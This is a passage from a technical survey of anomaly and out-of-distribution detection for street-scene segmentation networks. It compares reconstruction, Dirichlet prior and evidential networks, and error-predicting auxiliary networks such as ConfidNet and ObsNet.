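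For a car, the absolute time matters more, and the 128 milliseconds alone are over three times the 40 that de Martino and colleagues allow for a whole frame. A newer graphics card would reduce this time, but a car's embedded computer may not be as fast as a desktop card. The light version is also less accurate, with an AP of 36.0% instead of 55.1% on Fishyscapes Lost & Found and 33.4% instead of 61.5% on Static. This may be partly because its label maps and reconstructed images are worse, which makes the comparison harder.

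In their 2021 table, Besnier and colleagues give reconstruction ticks for speed, memory and accuracy, citing SynthCP as the example. The speed tick is inconsistent with the rest of the table, because SynthCP makes three sequential passes through large networks, two of them through the segmentation network, while the three-member ensemble gets a dash. The memory tick is easier to defend for SynthCP, which keeps one extra network, as ObsNet does. It doesn't suit SynBoost, which keeps three extra networks and has to shrink its images partly because of limited GPU memory. SynthCP's small lead over the MSP on StreetHazards is weak support for the accuracy tick, and SynBoost's much better results depend on more networks and on examples of unknown objects.

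Gummadi and colleagues, by contrast, judged SynBoost too slow for robots that need to react in real time and left it out of their accuracy comparison. They timed it at 1,055.5 milliseconds, against 24.5 for their segmentation network. The gap seems too large to come from reconstruction alone, since Di Biase and colleagues measured only 258 milliseconds for the extra stages on an older card. But even 258 milliseconds is too slow for the real-time use Gummadi and colleagues have in mind.

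### Depth estimation

A depth network produces no class probabilities to turn into a score and no label map from which to reconstruct the image. An autoencoder can still score the input image, but it uses no information about the depth network and has the same difficulties with street scenes.

In 2023, Hornauer and colleagues used image reconstruction to detect unfamiliar inputs to a depth network. They keep the network's trained encoder fixed and train a new decoder, using only ordinary images, to reconstruct the image from the encoder's features. The decoder should reconstruct unfamiliar images poorly. The encoder already runs to predict depth, so detection adds only a pass through the new decoder. Because the encoder is fixed, the depth predictions don't change.

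This method uses the reconstruction error to decide whether a whole image is unfamiliar. Finding a single unknown object in a familiar scene is harder, because the decoder may copy the object or blur the texture around it, as an ordinary autoencoder does.

The gradient method that Hornauer and Belagiannis published in 2022 needs no additional decoder. It runs the depth network on the image and on its mirror image, then flips the second depth map back. Computing gradients requires a loss, and the true distances are not available at test time, so the method uses the disagreement between the two maps as the loss. Large gradients inside the network indicate pixels whose predicted distance is probably wrong. This takes two forward passes and at least part of a backward pass. The method mainly detects depth errors, so it can miss an unknown object if the network predicts the object's distance correctly,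 though a correct distance may be enough for a car that only needs to avoid the object.

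## Dirichlet prior networks

Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles detect unknown objects partly by measuring disagreement between several predictions for the same pixel, and each prediction takes extra computation. A prior network estimates that disagreement in a single pass by outputting a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities rather than one set. It needs neither a generator nor a second network. Besnier and colleagues did not test a prior network for their 2021 table, so the three ticks it received there need checking against other studies.

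### Torn between classes or never seen

Suppose a segmentation network gives a pixel a probability of one third each for road, pavement and terrain. The pixel may lie on a worn kerb of a kind that human labellers have assigned to all three classes. In that case, the network has trained on many such pixels and the even split is correct. Or the pixel may show something absent from the training data, and the even split is only a guess. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, call the first kind of uncertainty data uncertainty and the second distributional uncertainty. The softmax probabilities are the same in both cases, so no score computed from them can distinguish the two.

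A prior network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which gives a probability density to every possible set of class probabilities $\mu = (\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K)$:

$$\text{Dir}(\mu \mid \alpha) = \frac{1}{B(\alpha)} \; \mu_1^{\alpha_1-1} \, \mu_2^{\alpha_2-1} \cdots \mu_K^{\alpha_K-1}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \dots + \alpha_K$$

The constant $B(\alpha)$ makes the density integrate to 1. Each class $c$ has a concentration parameter $\alpha_c$, and the sum of these parameters, $\alpha_0$, is the precision. The expected probability of class $c$ is $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$. Multiplying every parameter by 100 leaves the expected probabilities unchanged but concentrates the distribution much more tightly around them.

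The mutual information used with dropout has an exact formula here, so it requires no sampling:

$$\text{MI} = -\sum_{c=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0} - \psi(\alpha_c+1) + \psi(\alpha_0+1)\right)$$

The digamma function $\psi$ is the derivative of $\ln \Gamma$, where the gamma function $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions. For three equal parameters, the formula reduces to $\ln 3$ minus the difference $\psi(\alpha_0+1) - \psi(\alpha_c+1)$. With parameters (1, 1, 1), that difference is $1/2 + 1/3 = 0.833$, and the mutual information is $1.099 - 0.833 = 0.265$ nats, the unit for natural logarithms. With (100, 100, 100), the difference is the sum of $1/101$, $1/102$ and so on up to $1/300$, which is 1.095, so the mutual information is only 0.003 nats.

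| Parameters | Expected probabilities | Entropy | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1/3 each | 1.099 | 0.265 | −0.69 |
| (100, 100, 100) | 1/3 each | 1.099 | 0.003 | −4.52 |
| (100, 1, 1) | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.110 | 0.008 | −7.25 |

Parameters of (1, 1, 1) make every set of probabilities equally likely, which suits an unknown object. The kerb should get something like (100, 100, 100), and an ordinary road pixel something like (100, 1, 1). Entropy can't distinguish the unknown object from the kerb, but mutual information and the differential entropy in the last column can. Differential entropy measures how widely the density spreads. It can be negative, and it is highest for the flat distribution.

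An ordinary segmentation network is already close to a prior network. If the Dirichlet parameters are $\alpha_c = e^{z_c}$, where $z_c$ is the logit for class $c$, the expected probabilities are exactly the softmax probabilities. The precision is then $\sum_c e^{z_c}$, so the energy score at a temperature of 1 is minus the logarithm of the precision. Malinin and Gales point out that ordinary training does not determine the precision, because the softmax cancels any factor common to all the parameters. Ordinary training therefore leaves the energy score undetermined too, whereas a prior network is trained to make the precision meaningful.

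### Sharp and flat targets

The training loss compares the predicted Dirichlet with a target using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$\text{KL}[p \,\|\, q] = \int p(\mu) \ln \frac{p(\mu)}{q(\mu)} \, d\mu$$

It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes its value. Malinin and Gales minimise

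$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\text{KL}[\text{Dir}(\mu \mid \hat{\alpha}) \,\|\, p(\mu \mid x)]\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\text{KL}[\text{Dir}(\mu \mid \tilde{\alpha}) \,\|\, p(\mu \mid x)]\big]$$

where $p(\mu \mid x)$ is the Dirichlet that the network predicts for input $x$. For familiar inputs, the target $\hat{\alpha}$ is a sharp Dirichlet near the corner of the correct class. They set its precision by hand, to 100 or 1,000 depending on the dataset, and move a little of the probability to the other classes because an exact corner is hard to learn. For outlier data, every parameter of the target $\tilde{\alpha}$ is 1, which makes it flat. On the harder datasets they also added the usual classification loss.

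The method therefore needs outlier data during training. For handwritten digits, Malinin and Gales generated artificial outliers. For CIFAR-10, they used CIFAR-100, whose classes are different. They then tested the network on three other image collections, with these AUROCs in percent:

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary network, entropy | Dropout, entropy | Prior network, MSP | Prior network, differential entropy |
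|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 90.8 | 90.6 | 98.1 | 98.5 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Objects (TinyImageNet) | 88.7 | 89.2 | 94.3 | 94.6 |

The prior network performs best on all three, but its plain MSP does almost as well as its differential entropy. Most of the gain seems to come from training on outliers, and very little from the extra information in the Dirichlet. Malinin and Gales explain this by the lack of overlap between the CIFAR-10 classes, which leaves few inputs like the kerb.

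To create overlap, they added strong random noise to images of handwritten digits, in both training and testing, and used characters from other alphabets as the unfamiliar inputs. The AUROC of an ordinary network's entropy fell from 98.8% to 58.4%. The prior network's differential entropy still reached 99.8%, which is the clearest evidence for the method's central idea. But its mutual information scored 22.3%, far worse than guessing, because it was usually higher for the noisy digits than for the unfamiliar characters. The direction of the KL divergence probably explains this result.

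### Why the divergence changed direction

The 2018 loss uses the forward KL divergence, from the target to the model. Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, show that this causes problems when classes overlap. Each training example has one label, so its target is sharply peaked in one corner of the simplex. If similar kerb pixels are labelled road, pavement and terrain equally often, their combined target is a mixture with a peak in each of those three corners. The forward divergence heavily penalises a model for assigning low density where the target density is high. A single Dirichlet can cover all three corners only if its parameters fall below 1, which pushes the density outwards and lowers the precision.

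The reverse divergence puts the model first, and it combines the separate targets into a single Dirichlet whose parameters are the average of theirs. For targets of (101, 1, 1), (1, 101, 1) and (1, 1, 101), the average is about (34.3, 34.3, 34.3), which has a peak in the centre, as the kerb should. For the same targets, the best fit under the forward divergence is about (0.22, 0.22, 0.22).

| Case | Parameters | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
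|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier target | (1, 1, 1) | 0.265 | −0.69 |
| Kerb, forward divergence | (0.22, 0.22, 0.22) | 0.66 | −4.2 |
| Kerb, reverse divergence | (34.3, 34.3, 34.3) | 0.010 | −3.5 |

Under the forward divergence, the kerb has higher mutual information than the outlier target, which would reverse their ranking, as happened with the noisy digits. Differential entropy still ranks the outlier highest, as it did in that experiment. Malinin and Gales found the same pattern on artificial data with three overlapping classes, where mutual information after forward training was higher along the class boundaries than far from the training data. This matters a great deal for street scenes because class boundaries already cause many false alarms.

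Training with the forward divergence also made classification less accurate. On CIFAR-10, the error rate was 8.0% for an ordinary network, 14.7% after forward training and 7.5% after reverse training. The 2018 prior network had reached 8.5%, but its training included the usual classification loss, which the 2019 comparison left out. On CIFAR-100, the error rate was 28.1% after reverse training, compared with 30.4% for the ordinary network.

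Reverse training also improved detection. With mutual information as the score, it raised the AUROC on LSUN scenes from 91.6% to 95.7%, compared with 93.2% for an ensemble of five networks. But a prior network trained on CIFAR-100, with TinyImageNet as outlier data, scored 100.0% on LSUN and only 57.8% on CIFAR-10. The ensemble, which used no outlier data, reached 76.5% on CIFAR-10. Malinin and Gales attribute the poor CIFAR-10 result to the classifier and the choice of outlier data rather than the loss. Whatever the cause, the result is a concern for cars, because nobody can choose outlier data to match the objects a car will meet.

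### Evidence instead of outlier data

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, train a Dirichlet network without outliers. They replace the softmax with a function that outputs a number $e_k \geq 0$ for each class, which they interpret as the amount of evidence for it. The concentration parameters are $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$, and with $S$ as their sum (the precision), the belief in each class and the overall uncertainty are

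$$b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad u + \sum_{k=1}^{K} b_k = 1$$

With no evidence, the Dirichlet is flat and $u = 1$. With ten classes, 40 units of evidence for one class and none for the others give $S = 50$, a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. The expected probability of that class is $41/50 = 0.82$. Since $u$ depends only on the precision, it ranks pixels differently from entropy. For example, a kerb pixel with plenty of evidence for three classes gets a low $u$ even if its entropy is high.

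For each example, the loss is the expected squared error between the label and probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet. With $y_k = 1$ for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat{p}_k = \alpha_k / S$, it works out as

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ (y_k - \hat{p}_k)^2 + \frac{\hat{p}_k(1-\hat{p}_k)}{S+1} \right]$$

The squared term measures the error of the expected probabilities, and the fraction measures their variance. A network can keep this loss low while producing evidence for wrong classes. For example, Sensoy and colleagues note that a large circle in an image of a digit is a good sign of a 0 but also occurs in a 6.

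They therefore add a penalty that only evidence for the wrong classes can raise. For each training example, they remove the evidence for the correct class and measure the KL divergence between the remaining Dirichlet and the flat one. The penalty's weight grows from 0 to 1 over the first ten epochs, so that the network doesn't settle too early on flat outputs for examples it misclassifies.

When an image of the digit 1 was gradually rotated, an ordinary softmax network labelled it 2 between about 60 and 100 degrees and 5 between about 110 and 130, often with high confidence. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees.

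The loss has no term for inputs unlike the training data, so whether the network assigns low evidence to unknown objects depends on how it generalises. It should assign little evidence to an object that shares few patterns with the known classes. But a flat sheet of grey cardboard on a road may share enough texture with asphalt that the network assigns plenty of evidence to the road class.

The two approaches are closely related mathematically. Malinin and Gales show that the reverse KL loss consists of a data term and a term that rewards high differential entropy. Apart from a scale factor, the data term is the expected classification loss that Sensoy and colleagues had also considered. They chose squared error instead because the alternatives produced excessively high beliefs and less stable results.

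### Dirichlet networks on street scenes

Blum and colleagues built a dense prior network from DeepLabv3+ for Fishyscapes. Each pixel gets its own Dirichlet distribution, and the logits are the logarithms of its concentration parameters. They trained the network with the forward divergence plus the usual classification loss, using the void pixels of Cityscapes as outlier data. The anomaly score is the differential entropy of the Dirichlet.

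The table compares it with softmax entropy, mutual information from dropout, and a void classifier, which adds void as a twentieth class. The Web images are those of June 2019. The last column gives the mean intersection over union (IoU) on Cityscapes, and all values are percentages.

| Method | Lost & Found, AP | Lost & Found, FPR95 | Static, AP | Static, FPR95 | Web, AP | Web, FPR95 | Mean IoU |
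|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 2.9 | 44.8 | 15.4 | 39.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 | 80.3 |
| Void classifier | 10.3 | 22.1 | 45.0 | 19.4 | 56.8 | 14.7 | 70.4 |
| Dropout | 9.8 | 38.5 | 48.7 | 15.5 | 54.7 | 15.3 | 73.8 |
| Dirichlet | 34.3 | 47.4 | 31.3 | 84.6 | 43.6 | 78.2 | 70.5 |

On the real obstacles in Lost & Found, the Dirichlet network had the highest AP of any method in the paper, more than three times that of the void classifier. Both were trained on void pixels, so outlier data alone can't explain the difference. Blum and colleagues note that the streets in these images look different from those in Cityscapes, which causes false alarms in other methods. In their example images, the Dirichlet network distinguished unknown objects from unfamiliar surroundings, as Malinin and Gales designed it to do. But its AP varied widely across the examples, at 20.0%, 4.5% and 87.5%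 on three single images.

The FPR95 is much worse. On Static, catching 95% of the OOD pixels also flags 84.6% of the normal ones, while random scores would flag 95%. On an earlier set of Web images, the figure was 93.6%. The network evidently scores some unknown objects very high and others no higher than ordinary pixels. The simpler void classifier had a lower FPR95 on every set.

The Dirichlet network also lost almost ten points of segmentation quality. The forward divergence may have contributed, since it raised classification errors on CIFAR-10, but the void classifier lost as much without using a Dirichlet distribution. Blum and colleagues report that training with special losses, such as the Dirichlet network's, was often unstable or did not converge.

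*Identifying Out-of-Domain Objects with Dirichlet Deep Neural Networks* (Hammam, Bonarens and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to whole objects. A shared backbone feeds three decoders, one each for predicting a Dirichlet at every pixel, separating individual objects, and estimating depth. A layer between the backbone and the decoders outputs a mean and a variance for each feature and samples from them, which is meant to reduce overconfidence. The detector averages the precision, which the paper calls Dirichlet strength, over each object and flags the object as unknown if the average falls below a hand-set threshold.

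They trained on Cityscapes without outlier data and tested on Lost & Found. In the next table, the detection rate is the percentage of unknown objects that a predicted object overlaps by at least 50%, and the identification rate is the percentage that the network classifies as unknown. Both rates are for objects within 50 metres, using the MobileNetV3 backbone. The last column gives the mean IoU on Cityscapes.

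| Network | Score | Detection rate | Identification rate | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | entropy | 34.2 | 16.8 | 65.2 |
| Prior network | entropy | 37.6 | 19.3 | 66.7 |
| Evidential | entropy | 39.9 | 13.3 | 68.1 |
| Hammam and colleagues | Dirichlet strength | 43.7 | 56.1 | 69.1 |

The jump in the identification rate is impressive, but the methods weren't compared on equal terms. Hammam and colleagues scored the prior and evidential networks by entropy, which ignores the precision these networks also output. They describe prior networks as training towards a flat target on wrong predictions and don't mention outlier data, so their baseline probably differs from the original method. The identification rate also counts only unknown objects, so it doesn't show how many known objects the detector wrongly flagged.

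As printed, their own loss pushes the precision up for right and wrong predictions alike. It maximises the Dirichlet density at the correct label when the network is right, and at the point where all classes are equally probable when the network is wrong. The second case is supposed to produce a flat distribution, but a sharp Dirichlet centred on that point has a higher density there than a flat one. With three classes, the density there is 2 for parameters (1, 1, 1) and about 250 for (100, 100, 100).

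This might even help, because if every known object gets a high precision, including those the network mislabels, only unfamiliar pixels are left with a low one. Hammam and colleagues found that entropy was high on both known and unknown objects in Lost & Found images, while precision was low only on the unknown ones. The low precision on unknown objects would still be a side effect of training, since no term in the loss rewards it.

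All three Dirichlet networks in this comparison segmented Cityscapes better than the ordinary network, whereas the Fishyscapes network did not. Outlier data may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different architectures and losses.

### Can labels teach a network what it doesn't know?

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, question whether losses of this kind can produce accurate estimates of epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge and should shrink as data accumulate. Their main example is a coin with an unknown probability of heads. The network's distribution over that probability should be wide after 10 tosses and very narrow after 100,000.

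If the loss is only the expected prediction error, a distribution with no width minimizes it. For any convex loss, which includes squared error and the usual classification loss, a single prediction at the average does at least as well as predictions spread around it. Bengs and colleagues prove that the optimal distribution is therefore completely certain, whether after 10 tosses or 100,000. In the loss of Sensoy and colleagues, the effect is visible in the variance term, which shrinks as $S$ grows.

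The usual remedy is to penalize departures from the flat distribution, with a weight $\lambda$ on the penalty. Bengs and colleagues prove that the optimum is always completely certain if $\lambda$ is too small and does not converge to the truth if $\lambda$ is too large. They note that there may be a range in between where neither result applies, but even there the stated uncertainty depends on the choice of $\lambda$.

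For familiar pixels, the precision that minimizes the reverse KL loss is the sum of the target's parameters. If the target is 101 for the correct class and 1 for each of the other 18 Cityscapes classes, that precision is 119, however many such pixels the training set contains.

Sensoy and colleagues' penalty differs slightly from the one in the proofs because it leaves out the evidence for the correct class. The problem remains, because with this penalty nothing limits the evidence for the correct class at a pixel whose label is never ambiguous, and more evidence always lowers the loss.

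Bengs and colleagues also simulated a fair coin and a coin with a 5% chance of heads. They expressed the width of the best distribution as an entropy from 0 for complete certainty to 9.97 for a flat distribution. For the fair coin the results were:

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 4.87 | 1.58 |
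| 1 | 9.62 | 6.43 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 8.19 | 4.87 |

After 10 tosses, the choice of $\lambda$ alone moves the result from complete certainty to almost complete ignorance. The biased coin gave similar values.

For the larger weights, however, the uncertainty shrinks as tosses accumulate, at roughly the rate ordinary Bayesian inference would give. The paper's formula applies the penalty once per toss, which implies that the uncertainty should stay almost the same. The simulation seems to have applied the penalty once to the whole dataset, so it probably makes these losses look better than they are in practice.

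The criticism is less damaging for anomaly scores, which only have to rank unknown pixels above known ones and can do that even if their absolute values are arbitrary. The proofs concern a single situation that recurs many times, and don't show how precision on an unfamiliar object compares with precision on a familiar one. They do show that a precision of 20 can't be interpreted as a particular amount of knowledge, and that a threshold chosen for one training run may not suit another.

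Prior networks trained with outlier data also have a partial defence. Malinin and Gales set the target precisions by hand and present this control as an advantage over ensembles. The network learns how to treat outliers from examples rather than from the penalty. But this makes it a trained outlier detector, with the same weakness that appeared when CIFAR-10 images were too similar to the in-distribution data.

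Another solution is to train the network on probability distributions instead of labels. Bengs and colleagues observe that the difficulty would disappear if training could compare predictions with observed distributions. An ensemble supplies several distributions for every input, and *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) describes ensemble distribution distillation, which trains a prior network to reproduce them. After training, this single network runs without the ensemble but keeps the ensemble's measure of disagreement and its better accuracy. However, it will probably miss any unknown object that the ensemble's members all mislabel in the same way.

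### One pass, but a retrained network

At test time, a Dirichlet network needs one forward pass and outputs one number per class for each pixel. For Cityscapes at 2048 by 1024 pixels, this output takes 159 MB, the same as ordinary logits. The precision is a single sum over the classes. Mutual information and differential entropy also need about 40 million digamma values per image, but computing them takes much less arithmetic than another pass through a large network. The ticks for speed and memory in the 2021 table are reasonable, but they are based on the design rather than on measurements of a dense network, since neither Blum and colleagues nor Hammam and colleagues report running times.

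If a network exponentiates its logits to get concentration parameters, any logit above about 88 would overflow a 32-bit float. The largest logits in Brosch and colleagues' work were far above that. To avoid overflow, the software would have to work with logarithms or limit the logits.

The main drawback is that a finished network must be retrained before any of the scores can be used, because ordinary training leaves the precision undetermined. Besnier and colleagues warn that single networks of this type usually lose some predictive performance in exchange for speed, although their table lists only the extra OOD data as a drawback. In Fishyscapes, mean IoU fell by 9.8 points with the Dirichlet network and by 6.5 points with dropout.

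The accuracy tick in Besnier and colleagues' table is the hardest to defend. The Fishyscapes results were already out, and they showed that a dense prior network had the best AP on real obstacles but a worse FPR95 than softmax entropy on every test set. The reverse divergence might improve on this, but Blum and colleagues did not test it.

A Dirichlet describes class probabilities, so these networks can't estimate the uncertainty of a predicted distance. *Regression Prior Networks* extends the approach to networks that output continuous values, so it could in principle be used for depth estimation.

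## Auxiliary networks that predict errors

Most of the detectors described so far calculate an anomaly score with a fixed formula. An auxiliary network, which is either a second network or an extra branch of the main one, instead learns the score from the main network's mistakes. These examples require no extra labeling, because a mistake is any training pixel whose predicted label differs from the human label. But the mistakes involve only known classes, so it is uncertain whether a network that learns to find them will also detect unknown objects.

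### A branch that trades confidence for the true label

*Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (DeVries and Taylor, 2018) adds a small branch to an image classifier, next to the layers that output the class probabilities. The branch outputs a confidence value $c$ between 0 and 1. During training, a lower $c$ mixes more of the correct answer into the prediction but adds a larger penalty to the loss. DeVries and Taylor compare this to an exam in which students can ask for hints but lose a few points for each one.

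Let $p_k$ be the network's probabilities and $y_k$ the label, which is 1 for the true class $t$ and 0 for the others. The mixed prediction and the loss are

$$p'_k = c\,p_k + (1-c)\,y_k, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log p'_t - \lambda \log c$$

With $c=1$ this is ordinary training. As $c$ approaches 0, the first term disappears because the network receives the whole answer, but the second term grows without limit. The best value in between depends on how much probability the network gives to the true class. Since $p'_t = 1 - c(1-p_t)$, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

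$$c = \min\left(1, \; \frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda)(1-p_t)}\right)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the best $c$ is 1 when the true class's probability $p_t$ is at least 2/3. It falls to 0.67 at $p_t = 0.5$ and 0.37 at $p_t = 0.1$. The true class is unknown at test time, so the branch has to learn which features usually go with a low $p_t$.

The method needed adjustments to work reliably. The confidence tended to drift towards 1 for every image, so DeVries and Taylor set a budget for the penalty $-\log c$, raising $\lambda$ when the penalty is above the budget and lowering it when the penalty is below. Networks also sometimes relied on the hints instead of learning difficult examples, so only half of the examples get hints. For the confidence branch, halving the hints has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$.

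The third problem was that large networks learned to classify every training image correctly. Without mistakes to learn from, the branch began to give low confidence to easy images. DeVries and Taylor kept some images difficult by randomly cropping, flipping and masking them.

The method worked well on small images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, a VGG13 classifier wrongly accepted 41.6% of unfamiliar images using the MSP and 19.2% using the learned confidence. Learning the confidence raised the classification error only slightly, from 5.28% to 5.44%.

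DeVries and Taylor also found that misclassified images can replace unfamiliar ones when choosing the threshold. With VGG13, this raised the average of the two error rates from 9.1% to 10.8%. The thresholds were higher than the best ones for unfamiliar images, so the detector raised more false alarms but missed fewer unfamiliar images.

For segmentation, Angus and colleagues had the branch output one confidence value per pixel and kept $\lambda$ at 0.5 instead of adjusting it to a budget. The branch mostly learned to mark class boundaries, where most pixels with a low $p_t$ lie, and on PSPNet it was worse than the MSP at finding unknown pixels.

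With PSPNet, the branch had particular trouble on images of pure noise, because PSPNet assigned most of each image to one class and left few boundaries to mark. The branch did much better on noise with DeepLabv3+, a difference that Angus and colleagues call peculiar.

Adding the branch also lowered segmentation quality. Mean IoU on Cityscapes fell from 67.2% to 65.6% for PSPNet and from 79.3% to 76.6% for DeepLabv3+. One likely reason is that the hints weaken the training signal on the hardest pixels.

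### ConfidNet and the true class probability

Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, avoid this loss of quality by first training the classifier and freezing it. They then train a small network, ConfidNet, to predict the probability the classifier gives to the true class.

Suppose a network gives two classes probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35. The MSP is 0.65 and the entropy is the same whichever class is correct, but the true class probability is 0.65 if the first class is correct and 0.35 if the second is. A true class probability above 1/2 means the predicted label is right, because no other class can have a higher probability. A value below $1/K$, or about 0.05 for the 19 Cityscapes classes, means the label is wrong, because the largest of $K$ probabilities is always at least $1/K$. Between these limits the label can be right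 or wrong, though Corbière and colleagues found that the values for right and wrong labels overlapped very little in practice.

ConfidNet takes the features from the classifier's second-to-last layer and passes them through five layers of its own. Its loss is the average squared difference between its output and the probability the classifier gives the true class. For segmentation, its layers are 1-by-1 convolutions, which process each position separately. In an optional last step, Corbière and colleagues copy the classifier's encoder and fine-tune the copy for ConfidNet. This raises the AP for errors by one or two points but requires a second encoder.

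Training ConfidNet to predict only whether the label was right or wrong gave an AP for errors of 48.96% on CamVid, a set of driving images, compared with 50.51% when it was trained to predict the true class probability. The probability contains more information, since it distinguishes a pixel that the segmentation network only just labels correctly from one it labels correctly with near certainty.

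ConfidNet's gain over simpler scores was large on handwritten digits, where it reached an AP for errors of 57.37%, compared with 37.70% for the MSP. The gain was small on CamVid because the MSP already reached 48.53% and Monte Carlo dropout 49.35%.

### Too few mistakes

A more accurate main network gives ConfidNet fewer mistakes to learn from. Networks make more mistakes on images they haven't trained on, so Corbière and colleagues tried holding back 10% of the images for ConfidNet. For handwritten digits, the AP for errors fell from 57.34% to 33.41%. The classifier was still more than 97% accurate on the held-out images, so a set of 6,000 would contain fewer than 180 mistakes.

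On CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell from 95.56% on the training images to 65.96% on the held-out ones, the AP rose slightly, from 73.68% to 73.85%. On CamVid, the AP hardly changed. Holding back more images would provide more mistakes but leave fewer images for training the main network.

*Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020) reports that adding layers to ConfidNet did not change its performance on image classification.

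Besnier and colleagues saw the same weakness in segmentation. On BDD-Anomaly, when the main network was SegNet, an older convolutional network, ConfidNet had an AUROC of 81.9% and the MSP had 80.1%. With the more accurate DeepLabv3+, ConfidNet had 80.9% and the MSP had 81.4%. They attribute this to DeepLabv3+ making fewer errors.

However, a shortage of errors can't be the whole explanation. Rahman and colleagues trained a network to predict the true class probability for two segmentation networks whose mean IoU on Cityscapes was only 30% to 33%, so they made many errors. The trained predictor still did worse than the MSP, with an AP for errors of 48.54% against 50.31% for one network and 45.57% against 48.46% for the other. Another possible weakness is that ConfidNet takes its input from a single layer of the main network.

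### ObsNet step by step

ObsNet, the observer by Besnier and colleagues, receives more information about the segmentation network and trains on more of its mistakes. It has the same architecture as the segmentation network and starts from a copy of its weights. It takes as input the image and, through extra connections, features from several of the segmentation network's inner layers. The segmentation network stays frozen, so its predicted labels don't change.

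For each pixel, ObsNet outputs an estimate $o$ of the probability that the label is wrong. If $e$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, the loss is the binary cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L} = -e \log o - (1-e)\log(1-o)$$

Besnier and colleagues give errors two or three times the weight of correct labels. They also provoke additional errors with what they call local adversarial attacks. Each training image goes through four steps:

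1. Choose a random shape at a random position in the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the segmentation loss with respect to the image, and shift every colour value inside the shape by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Run the frozen segmentation network on the altered image and mark the pixels it now labels wrongly.
4. Train ObsNet to predict those marks from the altered image and the segmentation network's features.

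If $\Omega$ is 1 inside the shape and 0 outside it, the altered image is

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{seg}}(x,y)\big) \, \Omega$$

The value of $\varepsilon$ was 0.02 for CamVid and 0.001 for the other two datasets. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.02 is about 5 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image, which is hard to see. ODIN takes the same kind of step at test time, but in the opposite direction. ObsNet needs the gradient only during training, so at test time it adds one forward pass of a network as large as the segmentation network.

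Attacks can produce errors even in a segmentation network that makes almost none on its own. Besnier and colleagues also tried using the attacks to train the segmentation network directly, but its mean IoU fell from 49.6% to 41.6% on CamVid and from 44.3% to 37.8% on StreetHazards.

### What ObsNet needs to work

The table shows how ObsNet performed on CamVid-OOD after various changes, in percent. All versions below the first were trained without provoked errors.

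| Version | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, with provoked errors | 44.6 | 90.9 |
| Without provoked errors | 54.2 | 89.1 |
| Also without the copied starting weights | 55.7 | 88.7 |
| Also without the image as input | 57.0 | 88.2 |
| Also with a much smaller network | 60.3 | 85.3 |
| Also without the feature connections | 81.3 | 74.4 |

Each of the last four rows differs from the second in one way. Besnier and colleagues report AP values above 90% for these versions, which makes sense only if correctly labelled pixels are the positives. FPR95 is therefore probably the share of wrongly labelled pixels that are accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of the correctly labelled ones.

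The feature connections matter most. Without them, ObsNet does much worse than the MSP, which has an FPR95 of 65.4%. The image alone gives little information about where another network will fail. Removing the image but keeping the features worsens the result by only 2.8 points.

The smaller network imitates ConfidNet, with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. It performs almost the same as ConfidNet, which reached an FPR95 of 60.9% and an AUROC of 85.1% on the same images. ObsNet's advantage over ConfidNet therefore comes partly from its larger size, and the provoked errors add to that advantage.

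Besnier and colleagues also varied the area under attack and tested each area with two kinds of attack. One lowers the probability of the predicted class, and the other raises the probability of a different class chosen at random.

| Area under attack | FPR95, lowering the predicted class | FPR95, raising another class |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 53.2 | 51.9 |
| Scattered pixels | 61.1 | 54.2 |
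| All pixels of one class | 45.6 | 46.8 |
| Square | 47.4 | 45.5 |
| Random shape | 44.6 | 44.6 |

Most of the gain comes from attacking connected areas of the image. Attacking the whole image barely improves on the 54.2% reached without attacks, and attacking scattered pixels doesn't help at all. Attacking squares or the pixels of one class comes within three points of attacking random shapes, though Besnier and colleagues call random shapes essential.

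### FSNet

Rahman and colleagues also found that an error detector needs access to the segmentation network's inner layers. Their FSNet trains the two networks together instead of freezing the segmentation network. The detector has two encoders. One takes the image and a learned summary of the logits, and the other takes each pixel's MSP, entropy and predicted label. A decoder combines their outputs with features from the segmentation network to produce a map of likely errors.

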